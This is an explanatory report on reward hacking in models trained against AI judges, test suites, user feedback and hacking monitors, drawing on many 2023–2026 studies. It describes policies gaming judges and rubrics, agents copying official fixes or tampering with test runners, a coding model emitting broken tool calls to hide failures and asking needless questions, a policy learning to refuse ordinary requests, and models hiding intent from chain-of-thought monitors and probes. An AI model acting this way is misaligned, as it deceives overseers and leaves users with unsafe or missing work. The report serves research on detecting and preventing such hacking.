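A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted how safe it was to use as a reward. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Because the more accurate judge accepted more of the empty answers, it was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was exploited in only one of three.

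All 12 cases of exploitation were on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which problems they used, the run on hard problems showed exploitation and the run on easy problems did not. The advantage for an accepted empty answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. It would still be about twice as large without the division by the standard deviation, which one variant of GRPO removes. The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

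In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training. Six of these used models with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six. In the other four, a fixed rule made the judge reject one of the patterns, as if someone had patched that flaw. Exposure gave the right prediction in three of them. In the fourth, the predicted pattern never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time but was already accepting 26% of the model's answers overall, so using the pattern barely improved the chance of acceptance. Patching was also a weak defence, because in the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, the model began exploiting another one only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

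The experiment is good evidence of which flaw a model exploits first, but weak evidence of how often models exploit flaws. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The trained model has only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a current coding agent, and newer judges may be harder to fool with these tricks. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each planted pattern on at most 1.5% of the problems, so the researchers did not train against it.

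Exploitation could be easier in code review because coding agents readily produce half-finished fixes and patches that look like a familiar solution, whereas a lone punctuation mark is an unusual output for a model. The starting rates of these flawed patches are probably well above 19 in 174,760, but nobody seems to have measured a coding agent's exposure to a merge reviewer. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training studies of agentic verification.

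### When merged code becomes training data

An AI reviewer can affect training even if no developer uses its verdicts as a reward. When it helps get a change merged into a repository, the developer of a later model may collect that code for training data as an example of good work.

Merged pull requests make useful training data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub and discarded those that were unmerged, came from bot accounts or failed other filters. They trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on about 2 million of the rest, then trained it further on solved problems. The model scored 12.3 percentage points higher than the comparison model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs.

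The filters could not detect whether the code was safe. Zhu's team checked that each edit reproduced the merged code exactly, but relied on the merge decision as evidence of the code's quality. Excluding bot accounts also fails to remove agents that work through a person's account. The dataset came out months before Copilot's approval could count towards a merge, but a team repeating the process today could collect changes that only an AI had approved.

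Training on approved changes has much the same effect as rewarding approval. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods in one framework. Fine-tuning on filtered answers reinforces every answer that passes the filter equally and ignores the rest, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also makes low-scoring answers less likely. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that repeatedly produces several outputs, has someone choose a favourite, and retrains on the favourites. With many outputs to choose from, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^score and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Over many rounds, the average score climbs to its maximum, and the model ends up producing only top-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

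In code review, a hidden fault therefore does the most damage where safe code is rare. Suppose that on one hard type of task, 5% of an agent's changes are safe, 10% have a fault that the reviewer never catches, and 85% have a fault that it always catches. A new model that perfectly imitated the approved changes would write safe code one third of the time, more than six times as often as the original agent. The other two thirds of its changes would have the hidden fault, and the reviewer would approve them all.

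Further rounds would leave these proportions unchanged if the reviewer approved all the safe changes. If it wrongly blocked a tenth of them, the share of changes with the hidden fault would grow each round, and after ten rounds only about 15% of the changes would be safe. False alarms can therefore help hidden faults spread through training data, even though they seem like only a nuisance when the reviewer is deciding what to merge.

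In practice, training data also includes code that people wrote and reviewed, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that adding real data in every round limits how far the model can drift. The data is older than the model that learns from it. In DeepSeek's mathematics experiments, fine-tuning on filtered answers worked better when they came from the current model than when they came from an earlier version. Training on merged code therefore probably puts less pressure on the model than a direct reward does.

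Even a few bad examples can matter, however, if reinforcement learning follows. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle together with the program that tests the solution, so a model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. They had OpenAI's o4-mini produce about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. They fine-tuned six models that had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, then trained them again by reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward. All six almost never cheated at first, but two reached rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to zero. The filter was a program rather than an AI reviewer, but it had the same weakness of keeping cheating examples because they had passed.

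It is unclear how much of the merged code now available was approved only by an AI. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by coding agents in popular repositories and found that 1,249 of them (11%) had no comments from people. Some of these were never merged, and a person may have read others without commenting. Human involvement doesn't guarantee quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

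Developers also collect approval signals from people who use their products. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company has trained its models since 24 April 2026 on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out, but Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* lists "outputs accepted or modified by the user" among this data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains on live use. The user accepts the code in these products, but a user who relies on an AI reviewer may pass on the reviewer's mistakes.

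Merged code also doesn't show how much revision it took to get approval. Zhu and colleagues' dataset is used to train a model to turn the code as it stood before a pull request into the code that was finally merged. This training treats a fix that was right the first time as no better than one that an agent reworked until the reviewer stopped objecting.

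## Experiments that trained models against AI judges

Researchers have trained many language models against automated judges, though mostly to answer medical and scientific questions or follow written instructions rather than to write code. In these experiments, the judge's score almost always rises. Researchers also score the answers with a separate gold check to find out whether they are improving. Often both scores rise at first, and then the gold score stalls or falls while the judge's score keeps rising.

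### From reward models to AI judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They studied reward models, which developers train on human preferences to predict how much people would like an answer. The researchers used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. When they optimized a language model's answers to score well with an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization.

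Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval made wrong answers, including wrong programs, harder for people to spot. So people who approve merges could be misled too. But an AI judge is much easier to optimise against, because it can score every answer at every training step.

Newer judges are general language models that can follow written criteria and reason before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with such judges. The gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then trained three policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

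Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained against them eventually earned the top score of 9, but the gold score eventually declined every time. A larger judge only delayed the decline and let the gold score peak higher. Penalising the policy for moving away from its original version didn't prevent the decline, and neither did giving the judge criteria that the gold judge had written.

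Training against judges that reasoned first did not reliably solve the problem, although the gold score kept rising and climbed steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy with the most striking results, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge about what the task allowed. The gold judge rewarded this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to rule the trick out. The same policy also beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a separate benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers.

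The reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning. When reasoning judges were trained without that step, the policies trained against them showed ordinary reward hacking, and their gold scores fell. A possible explanation is that copying the reasoning also passed on the gold judge's blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool one judge could fool both. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict these problems. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that trained the Llama policy scored 85.9.

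A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of quality when the gold check is itself a language model. The gold check's configuration can also change the result greatly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied that configuration while keeping the same adversarial answers and judge scores, and the measured rate of exploitation ranged from 33.3% to 75.6%.

### Rubrics that reward saying more

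A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. An AI reviewer with a checklist works in much the same way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority vote of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% of both. Each run made five passes through the training data, which took 475 steps in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini.

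Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria the training judge had started to accept that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent gains. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points against the weaker judge on medical questions.

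Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained against the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained against the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something related to the requirement but less exact. In the invoice example, a reviewer would make the first kind of mistake if its checklist required an ownership check on both the web page and the mobile app, and it approved a patch that protected only the web page.

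The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, in almost the same proportions. Some of the stronger judge's mistakes may be the panel's own errors, since that judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did.

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, at 2.8 times their original length.

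The rubrics' design probably contributed to the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. A policy can satisfy most of these rubrics by adding material, but each added claim may be wrong. The researchers didn't test rubrics with a different balance, so they can't be sure that the balance caused the decline.

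Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one prevented much of the damage. The panel rated overall quality on a seven-point scale, without the rubric. It scored the policy trained against the weaker judge 2.26 points below the starting model on medical questions and 1.65 points below it on scientific ones. The policy trained against the stronger judge still scored below the starting model, but by 0.95 and 0.31 points, which made the declines 58% and 81% smaller.

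Putting the rubric in the original model's prompt was simpler than training against the weaker judge, and it raised the panel's scores more. With the rubric, the model's answers met 75% of the medical criteria by weight and 65% of the scientific ones, according to the panel. No version trained against the weaker judge did as well without seeing the rubric. In a merge pipeline, the equivalent would be to give the coding agent the reviewer's requirements before it starts work. This may help the agent meet those requirements, but it can't add any that nobody wrote down.

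### Judges with a known bias

Ordinary judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a judge one known bias at a time. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The score without the bonus served as the gold standard. The policy they trained was Qwen3-4B.

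The researchers tried four features on two sets of tasks and recorded the step at which exploitation began. They counted exploitation as having begun once the scores had separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Step 68 |
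| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

A short training run can therefore make a judge look safer than it is. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, they would have found no exploitation of self-praise on either set of tasks. They suspect that the policy did not exploit two of the biases because it rarely produced those features on its own, which fits the exposure rule of Lyu and colleagues.

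Once exploitation began, three of the four features spread quickly. The format spread more slowly, and the original model could produce it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three. A current coding agent is far more capable than the model in this experiment, so a feature's difficulty would probably slow its spread less.

The damage to the final models varied. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with an unbiased reward. Its score fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus, but rose slightly to 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with the bonus for blessings. In the last two cases, a developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have seen an improvement and missed that an unbiased reward would have produced a larger one.

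Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect exploitation from training logs. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but nothing that identifies the bias. It compares early answers with late ones, suggests a shortcut that the policy may have learned, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version found all six cases, and its estimate of when the shortcut began to spread was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three.

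Comparing a coding agent's recent pull requests with its older ones might also reveal habits that look harmless in any single change. But in all six runs tested, the model exploited a single planted bias, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm or whether it could distinguish several biases at once.

### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. If many rubrics reward a well-organised answer, a policy can learn one template that earns credit on almost every question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

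Suppose two answers each score 4 points above the rest of their group. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads shrink to 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion than for one that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, but they haven't shown that it is the cause.

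The experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to questions that were not in the training data. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it was too expensive to use on every answer during training.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gold score on scientific questions had fallen 21.5 percentage points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the length limit.

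The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average results between steps 400 and 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the gold score, in percentage points.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medical gold score | Medical gap | Science gold score | Science gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

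Removing half the criteria closed about 5% of the gap on medical questions and 21% on scientific ones. The improvement is modest but needs no extra calls to the judge. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked slightly better, because no near-duplicate remained to reward the same shortcut. Removing 60% made the medical gold score worse than using no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained. The benefit was less consistent in smaller models. In the smallest, removing half the medical criteria left the gold score unchanged and widened the gap from 50.0 to 52.5 points. Nearly all the results come from a single run per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

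Stopping earlier would have helped more than dropout did. On scientific questions, the model trained without dropout reached a peak gold score of 67.5%, ten points above the late average with half the criteria removed. But a developer needs to know when quality has peaked, and the training judge's score doesn't show this. A gold check can, and Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Dropout needs neither signal, but it is only a training method. Yang and colleagues always used the full rubric for evaluation, and a merge gate that skipped half its checks at random would let more faults through.

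Another approach is to repair the rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to look for bad answers that would get full marks and another to revise the rubric to catch them. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. Repairing the rubric addresses missing or vague criteria, whereas a stronger judge mainly helps when the original judge misapplies sound criteria.

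### Using several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce how much a model gains from any one mistake. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, basing the reward on how likely a judge was to answer "Yes" when asked, without seeing the right answer, whether the solution was correct. When the model was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the right answers.

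When the researchers trained the model for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that its conclusion was the only logical one. Averaging the scores of four judges (the model itself and three from other developers) made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model had found habits that most of the judges accepted.

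Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why extra judges may add so little. If J judges have errors of equal size and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this number of fully independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges is only as good as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is only as good as averaging 1.98. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they share, which training can then exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar proportions of mistakes in their two judges, which suggests that shared errors are common, though two judges can make the same kinds of mistake on different answers.

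Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal shared errors either, because judges that all overlook the same fault will all approve the code that contains it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish a shared error from real quality, so detecting shared errors requires outside information or further assumptions.

Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy stayed stable when they gave the judge the right answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when they did so for 1%. Giving the judge these answers protected accuracy far better than adding three judges, but it relied on problems with a single answer that is easy to verify.

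### How far the results apply to code review

The closest parallel is an AI reviewer that applies a fixed checklist and whose approval directly rewards the agent. A checklist can easily include tests, comments and error handling, which an agent can add without making the code safer. Security often depends on something being absent, such as a way for one customer to open another's invoice. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gave little weight to such requirements, and a code-review checklist with the same imbalance could reward longer patches that are no safer.

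The strength of the pressure depends on how the developer uses the reviewer. Most of the policies in these experiments trained for hundreds of steps against one unchanging judge. But OpenAI keeps its deployed reviewer separate from the checks it uses in training, so its coding agent may never train directly on that reviewer's verdicts. The experiments are better evidence of what could happen if a developer rewarded agents for winning approval than of what coding agents have already learned from current merge reviewers.

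Today's best reviewers are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, which should help, but they may still be weak judges of difficult changes to a large codebase. Recent models accepted very few faulty short programs but many of the Django patches labelled as incorrect.

One reason is the amount of material to review. Mahmoud and colleagues limited answers to 2,000 tokens, and the judge could read everything it had to score. A merge reviewer may need to understand code in dozens of files, some of which it never opens. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, found that GPT-5 judged unambiguous programming-contest problems almost perfectly, but it also cites work in which LLM judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, which uses real repositories.

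An AI judge that is accurate on a few repositories may be less accurate on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories had 80% exact agreement with human labels on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. A team that tested its reviewer only on the examples used to tune it would overestimate how well the reviewer works on other code.

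Code is easier to check than medical advice or creative writing because a developer can run it. Tests that the agent never sees could provide a gold check that doesn't depend on how convincing a patch looks. Rentschler and Roberts's result suggests that even a small number of trustworthy checks might help. In the invoice example, a test that requests another customer's invoice through the mobile app would expose the gap, but someone would have to think to include that test.

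## Reward hacking in the training of coding agents

In training, developers reward coding agents mainly for passing tests, scoring well with an AI judge, or satisfying users. An agent can game any of these rewards, but only gaming a judge closely resembles gaming a merge reviewer. The closest public evidence is in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), a report by Qwen, Alibaba's language model team. The team used all three rewards and found that agents could exploit both judges and tests.

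### Judges that read and judges that click

For web pages, the Qwen team first used judges that read the source code and looked at screenshots. A typical checklist had about 26 items covering what the page does, what it contains and how it looks. On 671 web tasks, these judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.81 or 0.91, depending on the judge model). But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages.

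Training depends on those individual comparisons. A bias towards long code, for example, could leave the ranking of the eight models intact if it helped them all equally. But training compares several answers from one model, so the same bias would favour the longer ones. When the Qwen team used these judges as the reward, the models wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. This raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

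The team then built a judge that tries out the page in a browser. Software first extracts the page's structure and the keys it responds to, and the system draws up a checklist of critical requirements and finer details. A planning model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or moving to another page. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages. The judge then scores the page using the checklist, the source code and frames from the recording.

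Planning every action in advance takes less compute than having an agent decide what to do after each click, and it keeps one bad decision from leading to others. But the judge then can't investigate anything unexpected. In the invoice example, it would miss the gap if it only opened the web page.

Models trained against the browser judge scored higher on test tasks than those trained against the other judges, and the length of their code stayed stable. The team attributes this to rewarding what the page does rather than how its code reads. In a separate test, the team had a model write four versions of each page, then fine-tuned it on versions selected by the browser judge. The model's score on a benchmark evaluated by people rose from 78 to 84. The gain is reassuring because it doesn't rely on another AI judge, but the team reports no equivalent result for selection by the older judges.

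The web experiment comes close to training an agent against an AI reviewer, because the agent writes working code and a judge that reads the code decides the agent's reward. But the judge assessed web pages rather than pull requests, and the team did not measure security. The result suggests that a reviewer used as a reward should run the code where possible. It does not show that running the code would stop an agent from exploiting the reviewer's other weaknesses.

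### Shortcuts past the tests

The Qwen team rewards agents for passing tests when they work on existing repositories. Each task starts from a merged GitHub pull request. The team returns the repository to its state before the pull request and keeps the pull request's tests, which must fail on the old code and pass with the official fix.

An agent can pass these tests by finding the official fix instead of working out its own. To make this harder, the team removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it, then reviewed how the agents behaved. The agents passed 60.0% of the time overall, but 72.3% when they retrieved a copy of the solution. They passed only 41.5% of the time when they tampered with the program running the tests, perhaps because they tended to try this on tasks they were already failing.

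The agent retrieved a solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but these attempts passed so often that training could make retrieval more common. The team therefore added a monitor that reads a record of each attempt, including the agent's commands, network requests and edits. It compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request, and reduces the reward when it finds a match.

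The team compared agents trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. On average, training with the monitor cut passes that involved a flagged shortcut from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%. Clean passes, those without a flagged shortcut, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The last column of the table is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Passes using a flagged shortcut | All passes |
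|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight percentage points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

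The same monitor also decided which passes were clean, so the experiment had no independent check. If the agent learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, it would avoid the penalty and its pass would count as clean. Total passes fell, which suggests that the agent didn't replace every listed shortcut with an equally effective unlisted one, but it may have replaced some.

The team also had to update the list during training. It regularly sampled attempts by the latest version of the agent, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI agent checked these attempts for new shortcuts, and recurring ones went on the list for the next round. It was important to include passing attempts because a successful new shortcut would at first look like an honest solution.

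An agent can pass every test without cheating and still write unsafe code, such as a patch that lets customers open each other's invoices. An agent that cheats by copying the fix from the original pull request may also submit excellent code. The monitor improved how the agents obtained their answers, which is valuable for training, but the team did not test whether it made the resulting software safer.

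Poorly designed tasks can also encourage shortcuts. If good work can't pass the tests, training may have only successful shortcuts to reinforce. The Qwen team used another AI judge to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests checked something other than what the instructions asked for. These faults were much more common among tasks that a model never solved than among those it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

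### When users supply the reward

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on people's responses to its work. The company collects these responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release, all in about five hours. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, this training increased the rate at which edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

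It also produced two hacks. One involved the tool calls that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Discarding the examples didn't directly reward broken calls, but they probably became more common because the failures that Cursor kept made ordinary attempts less likely. Cursor corrected this by keeping the examples and treating broken calls as failures.

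In the other hack, Composer asked needless questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking for clarification instead of making a risky change. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. If users accept only 30% of edits on a certain kind of task, an edit earns −0.4 on average, so training favours asking a question. Because of a flaw in Cursor's actual reward, the incentive to ask questions never reversed, and the editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

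Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training because users notice when the agent fails to help them. This is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, but a user may keep an edit that lacks an ownership check and never complain. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour, while a security hole can remain hidden for months.

User feedback can also pass through an AI judge before it reaches the model. The Qwen team used one to label more than half a million rounds of conversation between software engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Excluding initial requests, the judge labelled 20.0% of the engineers' replies negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. Accepting the work and moving on to a new request may count as implicit approval.

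The Qwen team trained the agent on the labelled conversations instead of using this feedback to train a reward model, because a stronger agent could exploit the gap between the reward model and what users want. This approach still doesn't reveal faults that the users overlooked.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

Penalising detected hacks can reduce hacking, but it also favours hacks that escape detection. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early warning of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a monitor that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. According to Khalifa and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini first learned obvious hacks, such as rewriting the script that graded its code. Under stronger training pressure, it kept hacking at high rates but wrote reasoning that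 hid its intentions.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied which monitors lead to this kind of evasion. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medium and hard programming problems without letting it write out its reasoning. The model could cheat by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. An answer that passed earned 3 points, whether it solved the problem or cheated, and code that compiled earned another half point.

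Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking. With an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, as the monitor and a penalty for each answer it flagged, most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models were only slightly better at solving the problems than the original model.

In monitored runs, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also compared with 5%. Both features could make a hack look legitimate. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, but the correlations were tiny, so the features by themselves explain little of the evasion.

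In the three runs that the researchers examined most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three judges not used in the training, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A team therefore can't assume that a new reviewer, even one from a different company, will catch what an agent learned to hide from the old one.

#### Why random mistakes did less damage

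Wong and colleagues also created artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts on which answers were hacks and flipping some at random, leaving the monitors 90% or 70% accurate. Although the real judge had been at least as accurate before training, these monitors prevented hacking as well as or better than it did, because their random mistakes gave the model no pattern to exploit.

The rewards show how good a monitor has to be. Suppose the penalty equals the 3 points for passing, and a hack always passes the tests. Hacking then pays better than honest work when:

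monitor's miss rate > honest success rate − false-alarm rate

Around the time hacking began to rise sharply, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly. At that rate, if the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, hacking scores higher on average than an honest attempt only when the monitor misses more than 25% of hacks. With a monitor that misses a random 10% of hacks, a hack scores 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real judge may also start with a miss rate below 25%, but training can favour a type of hack that it misses much more often.

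The monitor can miss fewer hacks on hard tasks before hacking earns more reward, on average, than honest attempts. The model initially solved 20% of the researchers' hard problems and 49% of their easy ones. With the same false-alarm rate, the monitor can miss up to 10% of hacks at the 20% success rate and up to 39% at the 49% rate.

Easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no monitor. 60% of unmonitored runs on the easy set ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hard set, and hacking started about 70 steps later. Hacking still earned more reward than honest work in these runs, so the monitor's accuracy can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that honest solutions were common enough to compete with the rare early hacks.

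#### When evasion did and did not appear

A light penalty failed because hacking still earned the model more reward, even when the monitor caught it. The model therefore had little need to evade detection and hacked openly. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but also put more pressure on the model to satisfy the monitor.

Wong and colleagues saw this most clearly with activation probes, small classifiers used to detect hacking from a model's internal signals. The model first used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Once hacking had become common, the model's internal signals also changed in a way that lowered the probe's score. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and weighted twice as heavily as the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers.

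The researchers then trained a probe on examples from three earlier runs of the same programming task. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, which fixed details such as the order of the problems, the probe prevented hacking and they found no internal evasion. In runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the internal signals shifted at least as much as they had with the original probe. A model that rarely hacks may therefore still have learned something about evading its monitor.

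Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the internal changes, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start. For LLM judges, removing flagged answers gave no benefit over penalties. The result for LLM judges is more relevant to code review, because an AI reviewer normally reads the code rather than the agent's internal signals.

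More capable judges worked better during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had performed similarly on a fixed set of answers. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate, partly because comments that justified the hack seemed to mislead it.

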